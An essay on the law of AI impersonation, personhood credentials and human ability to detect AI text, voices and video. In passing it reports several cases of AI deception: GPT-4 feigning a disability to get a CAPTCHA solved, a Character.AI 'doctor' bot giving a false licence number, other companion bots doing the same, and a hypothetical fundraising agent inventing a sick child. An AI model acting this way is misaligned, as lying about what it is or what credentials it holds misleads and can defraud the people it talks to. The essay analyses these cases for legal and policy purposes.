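Two justices worried about taking fraud law too far. In Justice Gorsuch's example, a babysitter who hides an old burglary conviction but does excellent work should not face federal charges for the lie. A small shop that lets its chatbot sign messages as "Susan" has a similar claim to leniency. Justice Thomas suggested that if the government knew contractors often lied about using disadvantaged businesses and kept paying them, the lie might not be material. Sellers could make the same argument about bots.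 If customers come to assume that every Susan is software and still buy the toner, a court may conclude that they do not care. The argument is much weaker in romance, because someone who knows that many dating profiles are fake may still care whether the one she fell for is.

Under England's Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a representation that he knows is, or might be, untrue or misleading, if he intends to make a gain or cause a loss. The offence depends on the speaker's conduct and intent, so nobody has to believe him. The Act also covers false statements submitted to a system designed to respond to communications, with or without human intervention. A shopper who lies to a "refund bot" for money is therefore guilty whether software or a clerk reads the lie.

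### Copying a person or a business

Fraud law protects the person who pays, while impersonation law can also protect the person whose identity someone uses. California makes it a crime to impersonate a real person online without consent, but only if the impersonation is credible and the impersonator acts knowingly and in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud somebody. The credibility requirement allows obvious parody. Other laws protect a person's name, face or voice from unauthorised commercial use, and a performer can often sue under them without proving that anyone lost money.

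A recent case shows why a victim might want both kinds of law. David Anthony Sanchez used AI to impersonate the streamer N3on and obtained $260,000 worth of cryptocurrency (Holt, 2026, *Man sentenced to 47 months in prison after using AI*). He used cloning software to persuade the creators of a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on an internet joke, that they were buying N3on's endorsement (Phillips, 2026, *Florida man who used AI to impersonate popular online streamer*). They were paying for N3on's identity, so the lie was plainly material. Sanchez's 47-month prison sentence punishes him for what he took from the memecoin's creators, but N3on would need a separate claim for the use of his face or voice.

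The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, has banned the impersonation of businesses and government bodies since April 2024. According to the FTC, the rule forbids materially and falsely posing as one of these organisations or its officers, or claiming a false affiliation with it. Violators may have to pay refunds and up to $53,088 per violation. The text of the rule, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, counts ordinary employees as officers. It therefore covers a fraudster's bot that introduces itself as a clerk at the victim's bank, as well as a human who does the same.

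The rule does not mention intent. PolicyRisk's *FTC Eyes 'Knowingly' Clause to Crack Down on Impersonation Scams* reports that a petition in early 2025 asked the FTC to add a knowledge requirement. Even without that change, a court can impose civil penalties for breaking an FTC rule only if the violator knew that the conduct was deceptive and forbidden, or if the circumstances made this clear.

The rule still does not cover impersonation of private individuals, although the FTC proposed extending it to them in 2024. TINA.org, an American group that campaigns against deceptive advertising, supports the extension in its *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, citing fake dating profiles, stolen photographs and "virtual influencers". Even the extended rule might not cover Daniel if the company generated his face and invented his name, because he would not be an impersonation of a real person.

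### When the artificial voice is enough

A caller can break American telephone law by using an AI voice, even without telling a lie. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", generally by requiring the recipient's consent. In February 2024, the FCC, the federal communications regulator, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. According to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024), this includes cloned voices. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024) notes that the recipient can sue for up to $1,500 per call. The ordinary amount is $500, with higher awards for wilful or knowing violations.

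The ruling followed calls to New Hampshire voters in a voice that sounded like President Biden's, as Cooley's *FCC* (2024) describes. The FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for disguising where they came from. But in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. His lawyers had argued that the recording never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in that primary. Impersonation offences often have conditions like these, and a careful impersonator can avoid meeting them.

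The FCC's ruling may also be less secure than it first appeared. NCLC's *Top Six TCPA/Robocall Developments in 2024/2025* described it before the Supreme Court held, in June 2025, that federal trial courts need not follow such agency interpretations in private lawsuits (*McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*). A judge can now decide independently whether a cloned voice is "artificial", though few judges are likely to decide that it is not, given the ordinary meaning of the word.

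This law does not fit well with the view that only the deception should count. A man who phones a widow and imitates her grandson himself is not using an artificial voice, while a company that calls her with a truthful synthetic voice may owe her $500. The law is aimed at unwanted calls, which machines can make in enormous numbers. It helps victims of cloned voices mainly because they do not have to prove that the caller intended to defraud them.

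### Chatbots that claim to be doctors

Most places forbid people to practise medicine without a licence, partly because patients cannot easily judge competence. Pennsylvania is using its version of this law against Character.AI, where users create and talk to chatbot characters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) alleges that an investigator told a character called Emilie, described as a "Doctor of psychiatry", that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie raised the possibility of depression and offered an assessment, then claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

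The state is seeking an injunction (a court order to stop the conduct), so it does not have to show that anyone was injured. The provision it relies on does not mention intent either. That makes the case much simpler than a fraud prosecution, which would require that someone at the company intended the lie.

The company could reply that Emilie was a fictional character, and that an actor who plays a surgeon is not practising medicine. The description "You are her patient" does read like an invitation to play a part. But an actor does not offer to assess a viewer who describes symptoms of depression, or assure him when he asks that the licence is real. A disclaimer at the top of the page would help the company less once the character had contradicted it.

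White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, tested characters from five other companies, Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI, and all five gave a false Pennsylvania licence number when prompted. White had to write the doctor's description on some of the sites, so the test does not prove that those companies meant to mislead patients, but it does suggest that they had not blocked an easily recognisable lie.

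Several states have gone beyond punishing false credentials. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. In Illinois, only licensed professionals may provide therapy, so a company can break the law even if its therapy bot states in every message that it is software. Illinois restricts the treatment itself, whereas Pennsylvania's case depends on Emilie's claim to be a doctor.

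### The makers of the tools

A fraudster who clones a voice usually relies on somebody else's software. Under American federal law, the supplier is an accomplice only if it knows about the crime and intends to help it succeed. A company that sells voice cloning to film studios and podcasters will rarely know that a particular customer is planning fraud. A company that advertised its software as a way to get past a bank's voice check would be at much greater risk of being held liable as an accomplice.

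Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 creates a narrower civil claim. A person can sue the supplier of a tool whose main purpose is to produce that person's voice or likeness, if the supplier knows the person has not consented. A website offering a ready-made imitation of one singer fits this description, but an app that can copy anybody probably does not.

The FTC's 2024 proposal would have covered suppliers who knew, or had reason to know, that customers would use their products for illegal impersonation. Legal Dive noted that it could have affected AI companies and payment platforms. That December, the FTC decided not to proceed with it "at this time". In September 2026, the FTC asked for comments on whether to address online platforms whose ad optimisation may promote impersonation scams (FTC, 2026). It did not propose specific wording, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Seeks Public Comment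 on Updating Impersonation Rule* (2026).

"Reason to know" seems a fair standard for a company that hosts its own cloning service, because the company can see when one account generates forty messages in an afternoon that each imitate a grandson in distress. The standard would achieve little against the publisher of an open-weight model, who can't see how people use the model after they download it.

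### People presented as software

People also pose as machines, as some did on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents. Companies may have a financial reason to pass off human work as AI, because investors value software that can serve a million customers without more staff.

Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete online purchases automatically. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. They allege that he raised more than $40 million with false claims about the company's AI, while overseas contract workers processed the purchases by hand (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Saniger pleaded not guilty that December (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025).

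If the allegations are true, the investors have the clearest complaint, because they were buying part of a business whose value depended on automation. A shopper who received the shoes she ordered at the right price is more like the toner customer. She might not care who filled in the form, but she might care a great deal that a stranger had read her address and card number. Fraud law protects money and property, so for that complaint she would need privacy law or the rules against deceptive trade practices.

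If a person is secretly behind a companion app, that may be the worst part of the deception for the user. Someone who confesses an affair to what he thinks is software, after the company promised that nobody would read it, has told a stranger. If that privacy was part of what he paid for, the company may have committed fraud.

The worker on the other side may suffer too. Asia (2025), in *The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy*, describes working from Nairobi as a chat operator for New Media Services. He earned $0.05 a message playing three to five invented people at a time, often taking over a romance that a colleague had begun. Many of the conversations were sexual, and the rules barred him from refusing or skipping any. A confidentiality agreement kept him from telling his wife what he did.

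Users sometimes tested whether he was real, and he came to suspect that they had paid for an AI companion and he was impersonating it. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* describes him as the human labour behind AI sex bots. His account is less certain, because the company never told him what users believed. If his suspicion was right, users were abusing or propositioning a man who could not leave, without knowing he was there.

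A user in this position may have a good defence of mistake, but the company does not, because it knows that its worker is human and has chosen to hide this. It should also foresee that people will write things to software that they would not write to a person. In English law, an employer must take reasonable care to protect its employees' mental health once harm to it is foreseeable. A company that presents employees as AI could meet that duty by letting them end abusive chats, warning users that a person may be reading, and providing help afterwards. Forbidding employees to leave any conversation would be strong evidence of a breach.

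Protection against sexual harassment by customers is less consistent. Many American courts have held employers liable if they knew or should have known about the harassment and did not respond, but the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit rejected that approach in 2025. Contractors may have no claim under employment law, and companies like those that Asia describes hire through several layers of subcontractors. These layers may not always protect the company at the top. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in 2024 that content moderators could sue Meta there, even though another company, Sama, had employed them. In principle, whoever decides that customers should believe they are talking to AI should owe a duty to the person those customers are actually talking to.

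### Lies nobody ordered and people who never existed

Fraud and impersonation law work best against someone who planned the deception. They do nothing about honest confusion, as when a lonely user gradually forgets that a clearly labelled companion is software. Nobody has lied in that case, so defenders of punishing false identity would accept this limit and leave it to disclosure law to require reminders.

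An agent that lies without instruction is a harder case, because there may be no human with the intent that fraud requires. Suppose a charity's fundraising agent invents a sick child, and donors give $80,000 before any staff read its messages.

The law can still make the charity give back the money. A person who makes a contract because of a material misrepresentation can usually cancel it and recover what they paid, even if the other side honestly believed the statement, and courts have similar powers over gifts made by mistake. Staff who discover the lie, or are wilfully blind to it, could be guilty of fraud if they let the agent continue. Until anyone suspects the lie, donors can get a refund but nobody goes to prison. That seems about right when the harm is lost money, but a refund does little for someone the agent has humiliated.

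The law has a larger gap when the false identity is an invented person. Daniel is not a copy of anyone real, so most impersonation laws do not apply, and fraud law applies only because he asked for money. If the company had built him to win her trust and then torment her, there would be no fraud. The student mocked by forty fake classmates, all of them one boy's software, would have to rely on harassment law, which is concerned with the effect of the messages on her and does not require a false identity.

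A legislature could make it a crime to pretend to be human. In the United States, the First Amendment would probably prevent so broad a law. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have received military medals, because a statement does not lose protection merely by being false. Congress replaced it with a law that applies only to people who lie about certain medals to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit. An offence of posing as human to obtain such a benefit would be much more likely to survive, but it would overlap heavily with fraud. It would add most where the deceiver wants something other than money, such as intimate photographs, though a legislature could target those harms directly and punish human liars in the same way.

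## The case for credentials that prove a person is human

Supporters of personhood credentials want real people to be able to prove they are human without giving their names, so that websites can be more careful with everyone else. By contrast, an offence of posing as human would punish deceivers only after they were caught, and disclosure laws depend on operators to tell the truth about their bots.

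*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets out the proposal in detail. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, Oxford and many other organisations, who disagree about the best design and do not recommend one. They think AI systems cannot pass for a person in the physical world or break advanced cryptography, and the proposal relies on both limits. If an issuer requires an offline step, such as a visit or a passport that the applicant once had to collect in person, only people should be able to enrol.

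### One credential per person, and a new name on every site

An issuer must try to give each person no more than one credential, so it has to check at enrolment that the applicant does not already have one from that issuer. Because people may lose, sell or lend their credentials, the issuer also has to make credentials expire or periodically ask holders to confirm that they still control them. The limit applies to each issuer separately, so a person could hold one credential from her government and another from a charity.

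The credential must also give its holder unlinkable pseudonyms. She would have one lasting pseudonym on a dating site and a different one on a political forum, and neither site could use the credential to learn that both belong to her. The issuer could not trace her either, even if it pooled its records with both sites.

The limit would keep a fraudster from collecting as many credentials as he liked, and the pseudonyms would prevent the credential from leaving a record everywhere its holder went, as an identity card would. Adler and colleagues fear that without these credentials, institutions overwhelmed by bots will resort to records of that kind, and they mention a 2024 Chinese proposal to tie online activity to legal identities.

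### From enrolment to the website

Suppose a woman called Nadia wants to join a dating site that admits only people with credentials.

1. She enrols. The issuer checks that she is a real person and has not enrolled before. It can use an identity document, a physical measurement such as an iris scan, or the word of people who already hold credentials. Personal vouching is good evidence that she exists but weaker evidence that she has enrolled only once, because separate groups of friends might each vouch for her.
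2. The issuer grants the credential. Nadia's phone creates a private key, which she keeps secret, and a matching public key, which goes on the issuer's list of valid keys. The issuer can record that somebody has used her passport number to enrol without recording which key is hers.
3. She proves to the dating site that she holds a private key matching one of the public keys on the list. She does not show which one.
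4. Her phone also sends the site a number called a nullifier. In a simple version, this is H(k, s), where k is her private key, s is the site's name, and H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The proof also has to show that she computed the number correctly, or she could make one up.

Nadia gets the same nullifier whenever she uses this credential on the dating site, so the site can tell if she tries to open a second account or return after a ban. Any other site has a different value of s and therefore gets a different nullifier, which prevents the two sites from matching their records.

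The third step uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and his friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, either swaps them or does not, then shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he can be confident that the colours differ without knowing which ball is red. Nadia's phone does the equivalent with arithmetic, usually in a single message. This makes the site practically certain that she holds one of the listed keys, without revealing which one.

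### Puzzles, identity checks and AI detectors

The best-known way for websites to keep bots out is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to be easier for people than for software. AI systems can now solve many of these puzzles, and even before they could, bot operators could pay human workers a fraction of a cent to solve each one. In one test, GPT-4, which could not see images, persuaded a person to solve a CAPTCHA by pretending to have a disability. Making the puzzles harder would cause more people to fail them. A credential avoids this problem because its holder does not have to outperform software.

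Identity checks can collect more information than a site needs. A user who only needs to show that she is a person has to reveal which person she is, and the site then holds a copy of her passport that could be leaked. The checks are also becoming less reliable. AI tools can produce a convincing selfie of somebody holding a driving licence, and criminals can buy photographs of real people with their passports. But a bank still needs to verify a caller's identity, and a personhood credential would be the wrong tool for that because a human thief would pass.

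AI detectors examine content, whereas a credential shows that there is a person behind an account. A detector won't catch a thousand bots reposting articles that humans wrote. It can also cast suspicion on a real person who uses AI. Adler and colleagues imagine a man who has lost his fluent speech to illness and uses an AI tool to speak in his old voice. Companies that screen calls for synthetic voices keep flagging him as a suspected fraud. With a credential, he could show that there is a person behind the voice.

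### Ten thousand accounts

An operator wants 10,000 accounts on a review site that allows one account per credential. If the site accepts credentials from one issuer, he needs 10,000 people to lend him theirs. If it accepts three issuers and each lender enrols with all of them, he needs only 3,334 people. Adler and colleagues accept this weakness so that users can choose their issuer. Someone who can get three credentials is much less of a problem than someone who can get a hundred.

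The price lenders would charge is uncertain, but the blockchain Idena gives an idea of it. Idena tried to give every person one account, one vote and one share of its rewards. Every one to three weeks, all its members had to solve six picture puzzles in the same two minutes, which made it hard for anyone to maintain several accounts. It also locked away a fifth of each member's earnings. A member who sold an account could still withdraw that money, which would destroy the account the buyer had paid for.

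*Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) reports that Idena kept bots out from August 2019 to May 2022 and largely prevented the sale of accounts, but people rented their accounts out instead. "Puppeteers" took control of other members' accounts and, at best, paid them for turning up to solve the puzzles. By May 2022, 23 people or groups controlled at least 40 per cent of accounts, and three of them controlled about 19 per cent. This happened even though the rewards were worth only $2 to $14 for about half an hour's work every one to three weeks. Nikulin helped to found Idena, so this account of its failure comes partly from an insider.

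A rent of $10 a month is therefore a plausible assumption. The operator's costs also depend on whether lenders charge per credential or for their time and effort.

| | One accepted issuer | Three accepted issuers |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials needed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People needed | 10,000 | 3,334 |
| Monthly rent at $10 per credential | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Monthly rent at $10 per person | $100,000 | $33,340 |

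Paying workers to solve 10,000 CAPTCHAs would cost less than $100. Renting that many credentials would cost far more at either price, and an operator whose fake reviews earn him a few cents each would have to give up. If the site closes a tenth of his accounts every month, he has to find another 1,000 credentials each time, which takes at least 334 new lenders even if each lends him one credential from each of three issuers. He also has to trust thousands of people not to talk, and his payments to them leave records that an investigator could follow.

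However, a ban lasts only as long as the credential. Someone who can report a credential lost and replace it the next day may return with a new key, and therefore a new nullifier. Adler and colleagues recognise that easy replacement weakens the limit, but that making it difficult would penalise people who have simply lost a phone.

Credentials would do much less to make romance fraud unprofitable. The $6,000 that "Daniel" took from one woman would rent one credential for 50 years, and he needed only one account. Adler and colleagues concede that a user could hand a verified dating profile to an AI agent, but argue that this would do less harm than many profiles working in parallel. That may underestimate the harm from an agent that can court several hundred people from one profile. The dating site would also need to limit how many strangers each account can approach.

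### Whether anyone has to look at the badge

A credential shows that a person enrolled, but not that she wrote a particular message or even still controls the account. Adler and colleagues admit that a dating site might struggle to tell whether a member verified herself and then let an agent write her messages. A court that has to decide who wrote a threat will therefore need other evidence.

They also leave many legal questions open, such as how credentials relate to identity theft law, and whether a service that is not allowed to demand government identification should be able to demand a government-issued credential. They do not work out who should pay when a credential misleads somebody. Courts will have to answer these questions by analogy to existing law, and they may choose different analogies.

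A man might threaten an account that has a "verified person" badge and say afterwards that he took it for a bot. If he noticed the badge, he was probably aware of a substantial risk that a person would read the threat, which would make him reckless. If he never looked, he may have been negligent, since looking would have taken a second. Where a legislature allows the defence of mistaking a person for a bot only to people who took reasonable steps to find out, he would probably lose it.

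The absence of a verification badge gives a defendant little reason to think an account is an AI agent if few people have verified themselves. Suppose that half of a platform's 1,000 accounts belong to people, and that a fifth of those people have verified themselves. Of the 900 accounts without a badge, 400 belong to people, so an unverified account has a 44 per cent chance of being human, compared with 50 per cent if there were no badges. If 95 per cent of the people had verified themselves, only 25 of the 525 unverified accounts, or about 5 per cent, would be human. It would then be reasonable to ignore an unverified account, but not to threaten it, since it might still belong to a person.

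Businesses may also have to explain why they did not check whether their users were human. American courts can find a firm negligent for failing to take a cheap precaution, even if most of its competitors don't take it either. In 1932, a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, though few owners supplied radios at the time. A dating site that promises "real people only" could face a similar argument if it ignored credentials that most of its users already held. The site would have a good defense as long as few people had them.

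### Lending a credential, or giving it to an agent

Suppose a student rents her credential to the operator of the 10,000 accounts, who uses it to defraud somebody. If she intends to help and knows about the fraud or is wilfully blind to it, she may be an accomplice. If she honestly believes he does market research, she has probably committed no crime. The victim would also struggle to win a negligence claim against her, because courts are reluctant to make one person pay for another's deliberate wrong.

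A legislature could go further and make it an offence to rent out a credential at all. English law comes fairly close to this for bank accounts. A person who lets a criminal move money through her account can be guilty of money laundering if she knows or suspects that the money came from crime.

The privacy that makes the credential attractive would also make such an offence hard to enforce. The review site knows the student's pseudonym and the issuer knows her name, but they cannot connect the two even if they cooperate. An investigator would have to identify her some other way, perhaps through the operator's payments. An issuer could keep a sealed record of who holds which pseudonym and open it on a court's order, but this would violate the unlinkability requirement, and an anonymous critic would have to trust every future court and government with her name.

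The same problem limits what credentials can do for people harmed by AI agents. Adler and colleagues note that a personhood credential alone does not tell a victim whom to sue. They propose suspension instead: if an agent does harm and its user fails to deal with it, the website can refuse to accept the user's credential for other agents. This may deter a trader who depends on the site, but it does not compensate victims. Agent identifiers, by contrast, can be traced to a named person.

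It can be useful to know that several agents belong to one person. A buyer on an auction site might have five agents make low offers so that the seller loses confidence in the price. If all five must use the same credential, the site can tell that they represent one buyer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement, in which each person has at most one root credential and all their agents are visibly bound to it. One purpose is to stop an agent from inventing satisfied customers to improve its reputation with other agents.

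A person who lets her own agent use her credential is still its operator, and the ordinary rules on operators apply. If the agent talks to people under a badge that marks it as human, she may also be deceiving them. Whether that amounts to fraud depends on what she hopes to gain and whether they are paying to talk to a human.

### What a careless issuer owes

An issuer that carelessly gives one man 500 credentials has failed at its main task. A website that pays the issuer for verification could probably sue for breach of contract, or for a careless statement on which it relied. A user whom the man defrauds with one of those credentials has a weaker claim, at least in England. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty to members of the public who relied on its audited accounts to buy shares. An issuer could likewise argue that an unlimited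 number of strangers might rely on its statement. The user would also have to show that the surplus credentials made a difference, since the man was entitled to one and might have used it to defraud her anyway.

European Union law may be more favorable to her. The EU's regulation on electronic identification makes providers of "trust services", such as electronic signatures, liable to anyone they harm by negligently failing to meet its requirements. A provider with "qualified" status has to prove that it was not negligent. Some personhood credentials might count as trust services, depending on their design and who issues them.

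### Adoption so far

The largest scheme is World, formerly Worldcoin, which Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to found. A device called an Orb scans a user's irises, and she receives a digital identifier on her phone. World announced in July 2024 that it had reached 6 million people. By April 2026 the figure was nearly 18 million, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026), which draws on reporting by Business Insider. That is less than 2 per cent of the billion people the company hoped to verify when it launched in 2023. Possible reasons include people's reluctance to hand over biometric data and having to visit an Orb in person. Some countries have also investigated the company or temporarily banned its operations.

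Platforms have started to use World's proof of being human. Tinder users who have visited an Orb can get a badge on their profiles, and Zoom and DocuSign offer World's checks as additional verification. Tools for Humanity, which develops World, began laying off staff in June 2026. In July the World Foundation raised $52 million by selling its cryptocurrency (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). World made its identity app available in more than 150 countries in October, but proof of being human still requires an Orb (EconoTimes, 2026, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*). That month it also launched tools for banks, which include verification of AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

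Governments could reach more people, because they already issue identity documents. British Columbia has a "Person Credential", and the EU has told its member states to offer a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three of the 27 had delivered one. In December, Gatis Ozols, a Latvian official, said that practically no country would meet the deadline, partly because the European Commission was still working on certification requirements. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) adds that the wallet will be optional.

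The wallet holds documents such as identity cards and driving licences. It is normally used to show who somebody is or what they are entitled to, so it is not in itself a personhood credential. A developer could build an anonymous proof of personhood on top of it, but users would depend on how well each country's wallet protects them from tracking. In *One wallet, 27 systems* (Euronews, 2026), digital rights groups said that the safeguards were not ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track.

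Researchers know little about what users want from these credentials. For *Personhood Credentials*, Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people in the United States, Britain and the EU about who should issue credentials, what evidence issuers should ask for and whether enrolment should happen online. They recommend letting users choose how to verify themselves and making credentials portable between services. But 87 per cent of the participants had a bachelor's degree and 65 per cent had a background in technology. The people most likely to struggle with a credential, such as an elderly widower or a refugee without papers, may want something different.

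### Exclusion, power and coercion

About 850 million people have no official identity document, so a scheme that relied on passports would exclude many of them. Adler and colleagues reply that issuers can use other methods, and that credentials might even give people without identification access to services they cannot use now. This is plausible for someone who lives near an alternative issuer, but the credential won't help her much if the websites she needs reject it, as they may well do if the issuer's checks are weaker.

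Adler and colleagues also propose a choice of issuers as their main safeguard against concentrated power. A single issuer could exclude people or impose its own terms, and its users would have no alternative. If there were several, a person who distrusts her government or dislikes iris scans could choose another issuer. Their other suggestions are audits, open-source software and perhaps an international body like the one that coordinates internet domain names. They warn that some schemes come with a cryptocurrency, which may give the issuer interests that its users do not share.

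But every additional issuer that a website accepts makes it easier for the operator to get his 10,000 accounts. With ten issuers, he would need only 1,000 people who each lend him ten credentials. A website that wants both wide access and a strict limit on accounts per person could favour issuers whose users hardly overlap, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. The authors suggest this, and it seems the best available compromise, though it gives each resident less choice of issuer.

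Coercion is harder to deal with. Ford (2020) argues in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* that online identity checks, biometrics and networks of trust all leave people vulnerable to coercion, exclusion and identity theft. A violent husband can make his wife enrol and then keep her phone. Adler and colleagues propose that credentials expire or that holders regularly confirm they still control them, which would stop a thief who has only the phone. But the husband can bring his wife along each time, much as Idena's puppeteers relied on members to keep turning up. An issuer that saw people in person could at least ask her in private whether she still controlled her credential.

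### Anonymity, and people without a credential

Credentials could help the anonymous critic whom a politician accuses of being a bot, but she could still be identified in other ways. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that websites can still track people through their browsers, and that a dishonest site might trick users into uploading identity documents by pretending to renew their credentials. If an issuer has enrolled only 200 people, proof that the critic is one of them also narrows the search for her considerably.

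Some people may stop speaking because they doubt that the credentials are anonymous, even if the cryptography guarantees it. A hostile government could also deny credentials to dissidents and then dismiss their writing as the work of bots. The authors raise both dangers. Foreign issuers might be able to give dissidents credentials, unless the government also controlled access to the equipment needed to enrol.

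People without credentials may suffer even if nobody means to silence them. Adler and colleagues use an economic argument to explain why a voluntary scheme could work for AI agents. People with trustworthy agents will verify them, because verification costs little and wins business. Others then become warier of unverified agents, which gives more people a reason to verify theirs, until a missing credential is a bad sign in itself.

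The same process could work against human beings. A website cannot distinguish a person who is unable or afraid to get a credential from a bot whose operator could not get one. The paper acknowledges that people may discount what that person writes, and suggests that websites keep their basic service open to everyone and ask for credentials only for extra features. She could then open an account. But the paper also recommends letting users screen out unverified accounts, and users who did so would not see what she wrote.

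Legislatures could protect people who have no credential where the consequences of lacking one are worst. They could require banks, emergency services and public offices to offer another way to prove that someone is human, such as a visit or a conversation with a staff member. They could also forbid platforms from rejecting a report of abuse merely because the sender has no credential.

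## Whether people can tell, and whether a notice protects them

If a good bot fools careful people about as often as careless ones, their mistakes are reasonable, and somebody else, such as the operator, has to take the precautions. If people could recognise a machine by talking to it, a court could fairly say that a woman who sent her savings to a bot should have asked it a few questions first, and websites would have little need for personhood credentials. Researchers have measured how well people can tell humans from AI in text, voices and video, but they know much less about whether a notice helps.

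### Five minutes of text

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and decides which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released the results of such a test in 2025 and published them in a leading journal the next year. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes decided which was which. Nearly 500 people took part across the experiments, some of them students and the rest recruited online.

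When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular human character, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, given the same instructions, 56 per cent of the time, which is too close to half to distinguish from guessing. Judges picked ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 21 per cent of the time. Models could still pass in a separate replication with 15-minute conversations.

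Judges who had to tell GPT-4.5 from a person did worse than chance. They must have noticed real differences between the two but misinterpreted them. Every judge who picked the machine as the human also mistook a real person for software.

The models were much less convincing when they were not told to play a character. Judges then picked GPT-4.5 as the human only 36 per cent of the time and LLaMa 38 per cent. Bergen thought the models could appear human but might be less able to work out how on their own. This limitation gives fraud victims little protection, because a fraudster can write the instructions, and a later experiment suggests that the models may not need them.

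In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen (2026, *Cultural Competence in Context*) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same game description as the human players and let it write its own instructions. The test was in Finnish, and they expected the model to fail, partly because its training data contains less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from formal Finnish. Each judge asked a person and the model at least three questions before making a final judgement about which was which. In 36 games, 17 judgements were right, 16 were wrong, and three judges were undecided.

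Half the judges first looked at language style, and judgements based on it were wrong more often than right. One judge relied on a missing comma and a slang word that the researchers translate as "gonna". Questions about memories, feelings and tastes worked somewhat better. Probing for known weaknesses of language models may have worked better still, though the evidence is weaker. Judges who had looked for signs of a personal life also ended up less confident. A witness who says she could tell from the writing style may therefore deserve less credit than one who is unsure.

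With only 36 games, the result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about one third to about two thirds. The judges in both experiments had only text to go on, and they knew that one of the two parties was a machine. Fraud victims seldom get that warning and have no real human alongside for comparison, so an unsuspecting person would probably do worse. But that person may have months instead of minutes, and can ask for a meeting.

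Knowing the other person might help people tell them from an AI. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to imitate a member of their team, using ten years of private messages. Friends and colleagues then chatted with both the system and the real person, and 13 out of 20 chose correctly. When the choice was between the system and a human friend imitating the same person, seven out of ten chose the system. Neither result differs reliably from guessing. The team would have needed about 85 rounds to have a good chance of detecting a true success rate of 65 per cent.

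The players also had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules barred questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" In ordinary life, a suspicious friend could ask that, although an agent with access to ten years of messages might be able to answer correctly.

### Voices and faces

A cloned voice is a software imitation made from recordings of a real person. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people and played the results to about 600 listeners. Half of the listeners judged whether single recordings were real. The other half heard two recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being warned that AI might be involved. When one recording was a clone of the speaker in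 the other, they said it was the same person about 80 per cent of the time. They typically said this about 11 per cent of the time for two real people with similar voices, so they were not just answering "same person" every time.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, compared voice clones with AI voices not modelled on a particular person. Müller (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, tested 1,768 people on samples from 138 speech systems. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, had people listen to whole conversations. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) covers recorded video. The table gives the mistakes in both directions, AI taken for human and human taken for AI.

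| Study | What people judged | Artificial, but judged human | Human, but judged artificial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Short recordings; cloned voices | 39% | 33% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Single sentences; cloned voices | 58% | 38% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Single sentences; generic AI voices | 41% | 19% |
| Müller | Voice samples from many systems | 29% | 36% |
| Li and colleagues | Conversations with nine voice systems from 2025 or earlier | 7–31% | 13% in English, 30% in Chinese |
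| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Recorded video | 28% | 21% |

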